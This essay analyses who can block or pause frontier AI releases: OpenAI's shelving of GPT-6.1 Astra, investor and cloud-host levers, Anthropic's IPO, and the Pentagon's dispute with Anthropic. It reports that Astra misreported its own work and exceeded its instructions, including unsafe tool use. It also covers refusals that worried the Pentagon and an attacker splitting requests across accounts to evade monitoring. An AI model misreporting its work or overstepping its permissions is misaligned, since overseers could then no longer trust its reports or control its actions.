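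Staff also need a safe way to report managers who break the rules. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its policy. Meta promises confidential reporting, anonymous if the employee wishes, and protection from retaliation. However, all of Meta's reports eventually go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and a separate governance team. An employee would have good reason to hesitate before reporting either of those two executives. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy dealt with this by sending complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board.

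### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done during a task. It also went beyond its instructions, continuing without asking the user and sometimes trying to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

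The model had improved in another way by becoming less likely to quit before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to train a model that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted limits. OpenAI was therefore giving up an improvement that customers would have wanted, shortly before its annual developer conference.

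It isn't publicly known who made the decision. Rai and the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes both attribute it to OpenAI, and neither mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. Under OpenAI's policy, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. Jain explained it to the press but may not have made it.

OpenAI stopped the general release but kept the underlying model, and scaling work could continue. It planned to find out why the behaviour had become worse, and it hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning to produce later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI later cited the decision as an example of how it was pacing the development and release of its models.

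Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. That is plausible, since an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its permissions is a bad product as well as a safety risk, and a sales director might have rejected it too. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, so the delay probably hurt OpenAI less than if customers had been waiting for a replacement. It still weakened OpenAI's competitive position somewhat, as thezvi thought it left Anthropic in a strong position.

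The case is good evidence that test results can lead someone at OpenAI to cancel a launch, but weak evidence that the safety staff or the board could stop a model that Altman wanted to release. OpenAI hasn't published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so outsiders can't check whether the company will hold its next model to the same standard.

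## What investors and cloud hosts can block

A developer needs enormous amounts of money and computing power to train and sell a frontier model, and much of both comes from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These companies invest in developers, rent them chips, sell their models and build competing ones. In the prospectus for its 2026 public share sale, Anthropic described its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Each role gives the cloud company some influence over the developer, but few of these roles include a formal veto.

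### The levers

| Lever | How it works | Formal veto? | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | The investor chooses a director | Only if the rules require that director's agreement | One vote, and early news of plans |
| Voting shares | Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers | Yes, with enough votes to defeat a proposal | Can change the board, usually too slowly to stop a launch |
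| Consent right | A contract forbids certain steps without the investor's agreement | Yes, for those steps | Depends on the contract, which usually covers finance and ownership |
| Instalments | The investor pays the rest only when the developer meets conditions | Yes, but only over the investor's own money | Can stop a training run that the developer can't otherwise afford |
| Computing contract | The host reserves chips for the developer | Only if the contract lets the host refuse or suspend service | Can stop a run if no other host has enough chips |
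| Exclusivity | The developer may sell a product through only one host | Yes, if that host may also decline to sell it | Can keep the product off the market |
| Catalogue removal | The host stops offering the model to its customers | Yes, but only on the host's own platform | Costs the developer sales |
| Support for a rival | The investor funds or hosts a competitor | No | Makes a hold more expensive for the developer |

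The power of a refusal depends mostly on whether the developer can go elsewhere. Suppose a developer earns 20% of its revenue through a host's catalogue. If the host removes the model and three quarters of those sales move to other sellers, the developer loses 5% of its revenue, which hurts but won't stop a release. But if the same host is the only one with enough chips for the next training run, its refusal stops the run.

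Removing a model also costs the host money. Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales made through their catalogues in 2025. A host can also warn about a model without removing it, as Amazon did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Investors and cloud hosts can also use many of these powers to force a developer to act. An investor can hold back its next payment until the developer improves its safeguards or releases a product.

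### The joint board that Microsoft bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI once reviewed models through a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) explains that the two companies established the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. The reviewers also looked for undiscovered abilities in the model. Microsoft said the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

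In 2022, however, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India through Bing, without their knowledge or the board's clearance and reportedly against OpenAI's advice. These details come from a *New Yorker* investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft had denied the story to the New York Times in June 2024, but soon confirmed that Bing had used an early version of GPT-4 in small tests before the board reviewed it.

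The board failed to stop the test because Microsoft could run the model in its own search engine. OpenAI could object, but it apparently had no way to stop the test itself. A hold on deployment therefore has to bind everyone who can run the model, because a partner with its own copy can deploy it even if the developer's managers and directors all support the hold.

### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

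Until January 2025, Microsoft was in principle OpenAI's only cloud supplier, so it could probably have stopped a large training run by refusing to provide chips. It then accepted a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer it new computing work before going to another supplier. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of the new agreement, and the companies amended them in April 2026.

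| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | About 27%, worth roughly $135 billion | No change announced |
| Computing power | OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but may use other suppliers | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| Selling OpenAI's models | API products only through Azure, with an exception for US national security customers | All products through any cloud, but first on Azure |
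| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Runs through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Runs through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until experts verify AGI | A capped share of revenue through 2030, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Some of Microsoft's rights were due to end when OpenAI reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim. Under the October terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The panel could decide whether a model counted as AGI for commercial purposes, but it had no power over whether OpenAI released the model. The April amendment made the panel less important because OpenAI's payments no longer depend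 on AGI (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research cover models intended only for research or internal use, and last until 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. Keeping a model inside OpenAI therefore doesn't necessarily keep it from Microsoft. The terms also allow OpenAI to release the weights of models that meet certain "capability criteria", which suggests that Microsoft has some contractual influence over open-weight releases. OpenAI's summary of the terms doesn't define those criteria. For models developed after AGI, Microsoft's licence requires "appropriate safety guardrails", but the summary doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate.

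The April amendment weakened Microsoft's position as a host. OpenAI must still launch its products first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Under the October terms, Microsoft could have kept most API products off the market by declining to host them, if the contract let it decline. Now OpenAI can take them to another cloud. But Microsoft's licence still gives it access to the models, so the amendment helps OpenAI release models without Microsoft more than it helps OpenAI withhold them from Microsoft.

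By then, OpenAI already had another large backer in Amazon, which agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion, according to Index.vn. OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion computing deal with Amazon.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Google has invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. Amazon doesn't disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owns, but in June Fortune (2026) reported estimates in the mid-to-high teens.

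These stakes come with very few votes. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Amazon and Google receive Class N shares. These have no ordinary voting rights, apart from certain legal exceptions, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. If Amazon sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become ordinary voting shares, but the buyer joins a group of shareholders who together have only 49.9% of the votes.

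Amazon and Google have more influence as suppliers of computing power and sellers of Anthropic's models than as investors. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft catalogues made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The hosts can see some of Anthropic's pricing and contract terms, and, according to the prospectus, conflicts of interest could reduce its access to computing power. Anthropic has several hosts, which makes it harder for any one of them to stop a release. But its models may need changes to run on another company's chips, and a different host may not have enough spare capacity for a large training run.

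Anthropic's contracts require it to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by the end of 2033, Amazon $110 billion by the end of 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times. Because a pause wouldn't reduce these payments, the hosts have less reason to oppose one, while Anthropic has more reason to keep using the chips.

A short pause would cost Anthropic fairly little in idle computing capacity. If Anthropic spreads its payments to Amazon evenly over ten years, it pays about $30 million a day. A two-week pause that left a tenth of that capacity idle would waste about $42 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $185 million a day, so the loss would equal less than six hours of revenue.

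A long hold is more dangerous because it can also slow the growth meant to pay for this capacity. Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that the company could go bankrupt if its growth forecast was off by one year.

An investor loses less from a hold if it also owns part of a competing developer. Suppose an investor owns 15% of one developer and 5% of its rival. A hold cuts the first developer's value by $10 billion, and $6 billion of that moves to the rival. The investor loses $1.5 billion on one stake and gains $300 million on the other, for a net loss of $1.2 billion. It still prefers the release, but a little less strongly than an investor with only the first stake.

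### November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, it discovered how much power staff and a cloud host could have. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and a majority of the nonprofit's directors could remove the chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's cloud host, had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat and no right to block the decision. It learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

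On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with the board. By early Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return, under a new board that kept only one of the directors who had removed him.

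The old board could legally have refused, but it might then have kept control of a company with almost no staff. The threat to resign was much harder to dismiss than one from a single employee, because almost everyone joined it and the letter said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for all. Microsoft also had chips and a licence to OpenAI's models, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. Money probably mattered too, as the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

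The evidence doesn't show that a dispute over a particular release caused Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI and reported in March 2024 that trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development hadn't led to the decision. Windows Central suggested that Microsoft's test in India, and Altman's silence about it, might have contributed, but OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

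The crisis is only indirect evidence about whether a board can hold back one model, because removing a popular chief executive threatens everyone's plans at the company, while a three-month delay gives most employees much less reason to leave. But if staff did leave over a delay, Microsoft would still be an attractive place to go. Its licence runs through 2032, and since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

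Microsoft received an observer's seat on OpenAI's new board, which let it attend meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024.

### Who runs the safeguards on a host's platform

When a customer buys a model through a host, the developer and the host share control of the safeguards. Trained refusals are part of the model, so they work wherever it runs, but someone has to install and update classifiers on the host's servers. The host usually knows more about the customer than the developer does because it manages the account and sends the bills.

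Logs are a harder problem because cloud hosts may not share them with the developer. In 2025, Amazon told users of Bedrock, its catalogue of AI models, that the models' developers couldn't see customers' requests or the models' answers. Microsoft made a similar promise about OpenAI's models on Azure, where Microsoft ran its own content filters and abuse monitoring. Many businesses want this separation. A bank, for example, may trust its cloud company with its data but not want an AI developer to read it.

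The separation can help an attacker, though. She could use an account with the developer to find flaws in a company's software, and an account with a host to write the attack. Each request might look harmless, and neither the developer nor the host would see both. The developer could look for suspicious patterns across accounts only if the host shared its logs or the results of its own monitoring.

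NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its checks on customers vary by access channel, which may make it harder to keep out malicious users. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud catalogues, so the inconsistency could affect a large part of its business.

Shared control can also slow a hold. Suppose a developer updates its own classifiers within three hours of discovering a serious jailbreak, but a host that runs its own copy takes two days. Attackers can keep using the jailbreak on that host until it updates. Anthropic's 2023 policy required its distribution partners to promise "similar" safeguards. Such a promise would be stronger if it set a deadline for emergency updates and gave the developer the right to suspend the model on the host's platform.

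### Checking who rents the chips

Several proposals would make cloud hosts check their customers and report large training runs, much as banks already verify customers' identities and report suspicious payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that cloud companies could keep records for regulators, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. A host can estimate the size of a job from the number of chips and the hours they run, without reading the customer's data.

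In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions.

Identity checks would add little for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose hosts already know who they are. The checks would be more useful against a front company renting chips for a developer that wants to stay hidden. For well-known developers, reports on training runs would be more valuable, because a government could learn about a run before the developer announced it. The 2024 proposal would not have covered most of those runs, since it applied only to foreign customers.

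A developer could also avoid reporting rules by dividing its work among hosts. Suppose hosts must report any training job above 10²⁶ calculations, and a developer plans a job of 2.4 × 10²⁶. If it does a third of the work with each of three hosts, each host sees only 0.8 × 10²⁶ and reports nothing. A regulator could detect this by collecting records of smaller jobs and adding them up for each customer, but it would still miss training in data centres that developers own. Neither identity checks nor reports would give the government legal power to stop the run.

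### When investors pay in instalments

Investors in young companies often pay in stages, so they can stop funding a project that is going badly. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995), Paul Gompers examined 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors checked more often on those in research-heavy industries with few physical assets, where outsiders find it harder to judge progress and can recover less if the company fails.

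However, paying in stages can encourage founders to make their progress look better than it is. Francesca Cornelli and Oved Yosha (2003) called this "window dressing" in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*. In their model, an entrepreneur who fears losing the next payment works to improve short-term results rather than the project itself. An AI developer might similarly rush a release, or choose the most flattering tests of its safeguards.

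The earlier calculation for holds can include a funding instalment. In that calculation, a hold cost $200 million and saved an expected $2 billion if the model was dangerous, so the cut-off was a 10% chance of danger. If missing a funding deadline would cost the developer $1.2 billion, after allowing for money it could raise elsewhere, and a hold raises the chance of missing it by 50 percentage points, then the hold costs an extra $600 million on average. A funding condition that rewards completed safety work could instead make a hold less costly.

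| Condition for the instalment | Average cost of the hold | Hold if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| No instalment at stake | $200 million | 10% |
| Release by a fixed date | $200 million + $600 million = $800 million | 40% |
| An outside assessor approves the extra safeguards, which the hold makes 50 points more likely | $200 million − $600 million = −$400 million | 0%, so always hold |
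| Release by a date that moves back during a safety hold | $200 million | 10% |

Paying for approved safeguards rewards the developer for delaying even a model that is certainly harmless, and gives it a reason to look for a lenient assessor. Moving the deadline back is simpler, because the instalment then doesn't affect the decision to hold. The investor would need some protection, such as a written decision from the safety committee, against a developer that calls an ordinary delay a safety hold.

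Published accounts don't include Google's performance targets for Anthropic or Amazon's conditions. If the targets depend on revenue or growth, they probably favour release. Cornelli and Yosha found that convertible securities, which an investor can exchange for shares, can discourage founders from inflating short-term results, because doing so makes the investor more likely to convert and take a larger part of the company. Anthropic can draw up to another $77 billion in convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. But its founders keep 50.1% of the votes even if these investors convert, so conversion would threaten their share of the profits but not their control.

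Anthropic also has enough money to survive a missed payment. It held $131.7 billion at the end of June and then raised more than $107 billion from its listing and a related private sale. The same condition would put far more pressure on a small developer that needed the next instalment to pay its staff. Anthropic's position could change, since its computing commitments now total nearly $900 billion.

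### Public shareholders and public benefit

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, becoming the first publicly traded company devoted to frontier AI. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers in the private sale. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion by the end of its first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

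Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares. If enough of them sell, the share price falls, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares. A lower price also reduces the founders' wealth, so they have plenty of reason to avoid a sell-off. Together they own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. A 10% fall from that price would cost them about $15 billion on paper.

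A long hold on new models would quickly affect Anthropic's results. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue. Anthropic now must publish quarterly results, so investors would see the damage even if the company explained little about the cause. Anthropic did warn them in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals, which makes it harder for a shareholder to claim later that the company hid that risk.

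Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This lets the directors accept lower profits to keep a dangerous model on hold. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of it.

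The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each of the interests they balance. It generally protects any decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it. Directors could meet that standard whether they hold a model back or release it. If they strike the balance badly, shareholders can sue but the public can't. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue need to own only $2 million of shares between them, or 2% of the company if that is less. Listing therefore made such a lawsuit far easier to bring against Anthropic's directors, because 2% of the company was worth $35 billion at its first-day value. Some shareholders might sue because Anthropic was too reckless, and others because it was too cautious.

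OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors have less freedom because its undertakings to the two attorneys general bar them from weighing shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. The company is still private. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes Altman calling September an "ill-advised moment to go public". In November, Brockman said he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

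While OpenAI is private, its investors can still negotiate terms that shareholders in a listed company rarely get. OpenAI has been seeking about $30 billion from investors including SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and it hoped to finish the round before Anthropic's listing. An investor in such a round could ask for a release deadline, or for a deadline that moves back during a safety hold.

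## What customers can block or demand

Customers can influence a developer because it needs their money, though they rarely get the board seats or consent rights that investors can negotiate. They can refuse a model or the conditions attached to it, demand a use that the developer forbids, or move their work to a rival.

### Size and dependence

Suppose a developer starts storing a firm's requests, and the firm puts the cost of accepting this at $3 million a year. A rival developer has no such policy, but its model is worth $1 million a year less to the firm, and switching would cost $4 million once. The firm should accept the policy if it is planning for one year, because staying would cost $3 million and leaving $5 million, but it should switch if it is planning for three years, when staying would cost $9 million and leaving $7 million. If the firm already used both models and could switch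 for $1 million, leaving would be cheaper even in the first year.

Whether the developer agrees to a customer's demand depends on how much revenue it would lose by refusing. It might negotiate with a customer that pays $50 million a year but will probably let one that pays $50,000 leave.

| Customer | Refusing a model or its conditions | Demanding a forbidden use | Switching to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
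| Small, with one supplier | Hurts the customer far more than the developer | Almost hopeless | Slow and expensive |
| Small, with several suppliers | Costs neither side much | Almost hopeless | Easy, but matters to the developer only if many customers do it |
| Large, with one supplier | Hurts both sides | Gets a hearing, though the developer knows the customer can't leave soon | A threat for next year |
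| Large, with several suppliers | Hurts mainly the developer | The strongest position | A threat for next month |

Customers can also use these powers to make a developer more careful. For example, a large bank could refuse to buy any model that lacks an independent test report. In the biggest dispute so far, however, the customer wanted fewer restrictions.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to remove its limits on military use. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts that neither side disputes.

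US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Department of Defense had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed some uses that Anthropic prohibited for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. In July 2025, the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

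That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop every limit and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's contracts for AI services.

On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, and said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both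 too risky to use and too important to do without.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

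The Pentagon's leverage came mainly from its effect on Anthropic's other customers. Its own agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. No private customer could have applied this pressure, because none could have ordered thousands of other companies to stop buying from Anthropic.

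Switching took the Pentagon longer, about seven months, even though it has an enormous budget and several willing suppliers. In March, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* (The Week) cited a report that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete for classified work.

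### Two lawsuits

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: a preliminary injunction blocks the designation | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
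| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation is unlawful | 25 September: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |
| Early December | A permanent injunction blocks it | It remains in force, and Anthropic wants a rehearing |

A preliminary injunction keeps things as they were while a case continues. The one Judge Rita Lin issued in California left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude".

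The D.C. Circuit (2026) denied Anthropic a stay that would have suspended the other designation until the main ruling. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

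In August, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had gone beyond the law. The Pentagon mainly worried that Anthropic might sabotage Claude or secretly alter it in an update. But Anthropic showed that it couldn't reach, change or switch off a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. The timing also counted against the government, because officials wrote their justification one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The day after the designation was signed, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the justification, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

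The Washington judges reached the opposite result in September. They held that the designation under the broader law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent.

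Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and saw little significance in them. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the refusals. An unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

The wording of the two laws explains why the courts disagreed about supply-chain risk, but not why they disagreed about motive. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the Washington majority found that the designation resulted only from Anthropic refusing a contract term, not from its advocacy. Lin's finding fits the documents better, because Michael cited the company's "increasingly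 hostile manner through the press" in his memo as one reason the risk had risen. The refusal clearly mattered too, since Hegseth's deadline was about the contract.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but the rest of the government can buy it. Defence contractors need to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court doesn't appear to have decided by early December.

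### When a usage limit becomes a veto

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and military commanders should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier who forbids some of them takes over part of that decision. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that missions depend on.

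Anthropic presented its limits on Claude's use as a judgement about its product. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law hadn't been written for what AI makes possible. It also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

A customer may find a limit agreed in advance annoying but can plan around it or choose another supplier. Having to ask the supplier for permission during an operation would be much closer to a veto. Michael said Anthropic had proposed something like this in December 2025, when its leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call for permission to make an exception to a ban. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The two bans look more like limits agreed in advance, though the Pentagon had good reason to dislike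 the exception procedure Michael described.

The bans were also weaker than either side made them sound. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. Separately, Claude's trained refusals could interrupt an operation even if the contract allowed it.

Later tests suggest that Anthropic's public models don't reliably refuse such work. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a study in which the evaluation firm Vals AI asked models to mark military targets in computer-generated drone images. Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73% of its responses to plain requests, and no classifier blocked it. Since 8 October, Anthropic's rules have barred customers from using Claude to build targeting software. The company called the results "not acceptable" and said it was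 adding safeguards. The study didn't test Claude Gov, and marking targets in an image is very different from firing a weapon. But the results make the fear that a model will refuse in battle seem less pressing, and they show that a written ban does little by itself.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July, it published the limits it said its contracts contained. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes those limits.

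| Subject | Limits Anthropic kept | Limits OpenAI says it has |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons systems |
| Automated decisions | No separate limit | No high-stakes automated decisions |

On paper, OpenAI's limits are at least as strict as the ones the Pentagon rejected. The Pentagon may have treated the two companies differently, which would support Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Or OpenAI's contracts may define the banned uses so narrowly that they cover only what is already illegal, and so wouldn't conflict with Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI's short summary doesn't show which explanation is right. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in a staff memo, but he had just lost the business to OpenAI.

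The full contracts would be better evidence, but outsiders can't easily get them. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with four AI developers (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

The effect of Anthropic's refusal also depends on the definitions. If OpenAI's limits actually block the uses Anthropic refused, the Pentagon changed suppliers without getting the uses it wanted, at least from OpenAI. If they don't, Anthropic kept Claude out of those uses but didn't prevent them.

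### OpenAI and Cursor

A developer can also end a customer's access to its models. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Cursor makes a code editor that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX also owns the developer of Grok, which competes with OpenAI's models.

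The decision looks commercial. It followed a change of owner, and no dangerous test result or misuse is known to have prompted it. OpenAI had an obvious reason not to supply a competitor's product. It might also have worried that SpaceX would use its models' answers to train Grok, but that harm would also be mostly commercial.

The 76 days' notice OpenAI offered Cursor supports the same conclusion, because a developer that believed a customer was helping attackers would want to cut it off within hours. A safety suspension should also end once the customer has fixed the problem, but Cursor couldn't change its owner unless SpaceX sold the company.

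If developers use the same contractual power to stop attacks and to suspend customers for other reasons, customers have reason to distrust it. A software company that has seen a competitor lose its supplier may insist on a contract that makes any suspension difficult. That could make it harder for the developer to stop a real attack through the company's account.

### Writing a hold into the contract

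A developer can put a model on hold more easily if its customers have already agreed to the consequences in their contracts.

| Term | What it should settle | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Which uses are banned, and who decides doubtful cases | The two sides argue during an emergency |
| Identity checks | How the customer verifies its own users and those of any reseller | A banned user gets in through an approved account |
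| Audit | Which records the developer or an agreed outsider may inspect | Nobody discovers a breach |
| Suspension | When the developer may stop a user, an ability or the whole model | The developer has to choose between doing nothing and ending the contract |
| Notice | How much warning the customer gets for each kind of change | Customers treat every safety measure as a broken promise |
| Fallback model | What replaces a suspended model, and whether the customer has tested it | The customer's work stops |

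Identity checks have to cover individual users as well as the company that signs the contract. After a US export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. A developer can't easily check this itself when its customer has 20,000 staff.

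The contract should provide for both immediate suspension and advance notice. It could let the developer suspend service immediately for a short list of safety reasons, with a written explanation within a day or two, and require 90 days' notice for business reasons. The developer could still suspend service before any arbitration, but an outside arbitrator could award the customer damages if the developer had called a business decision a safety one.

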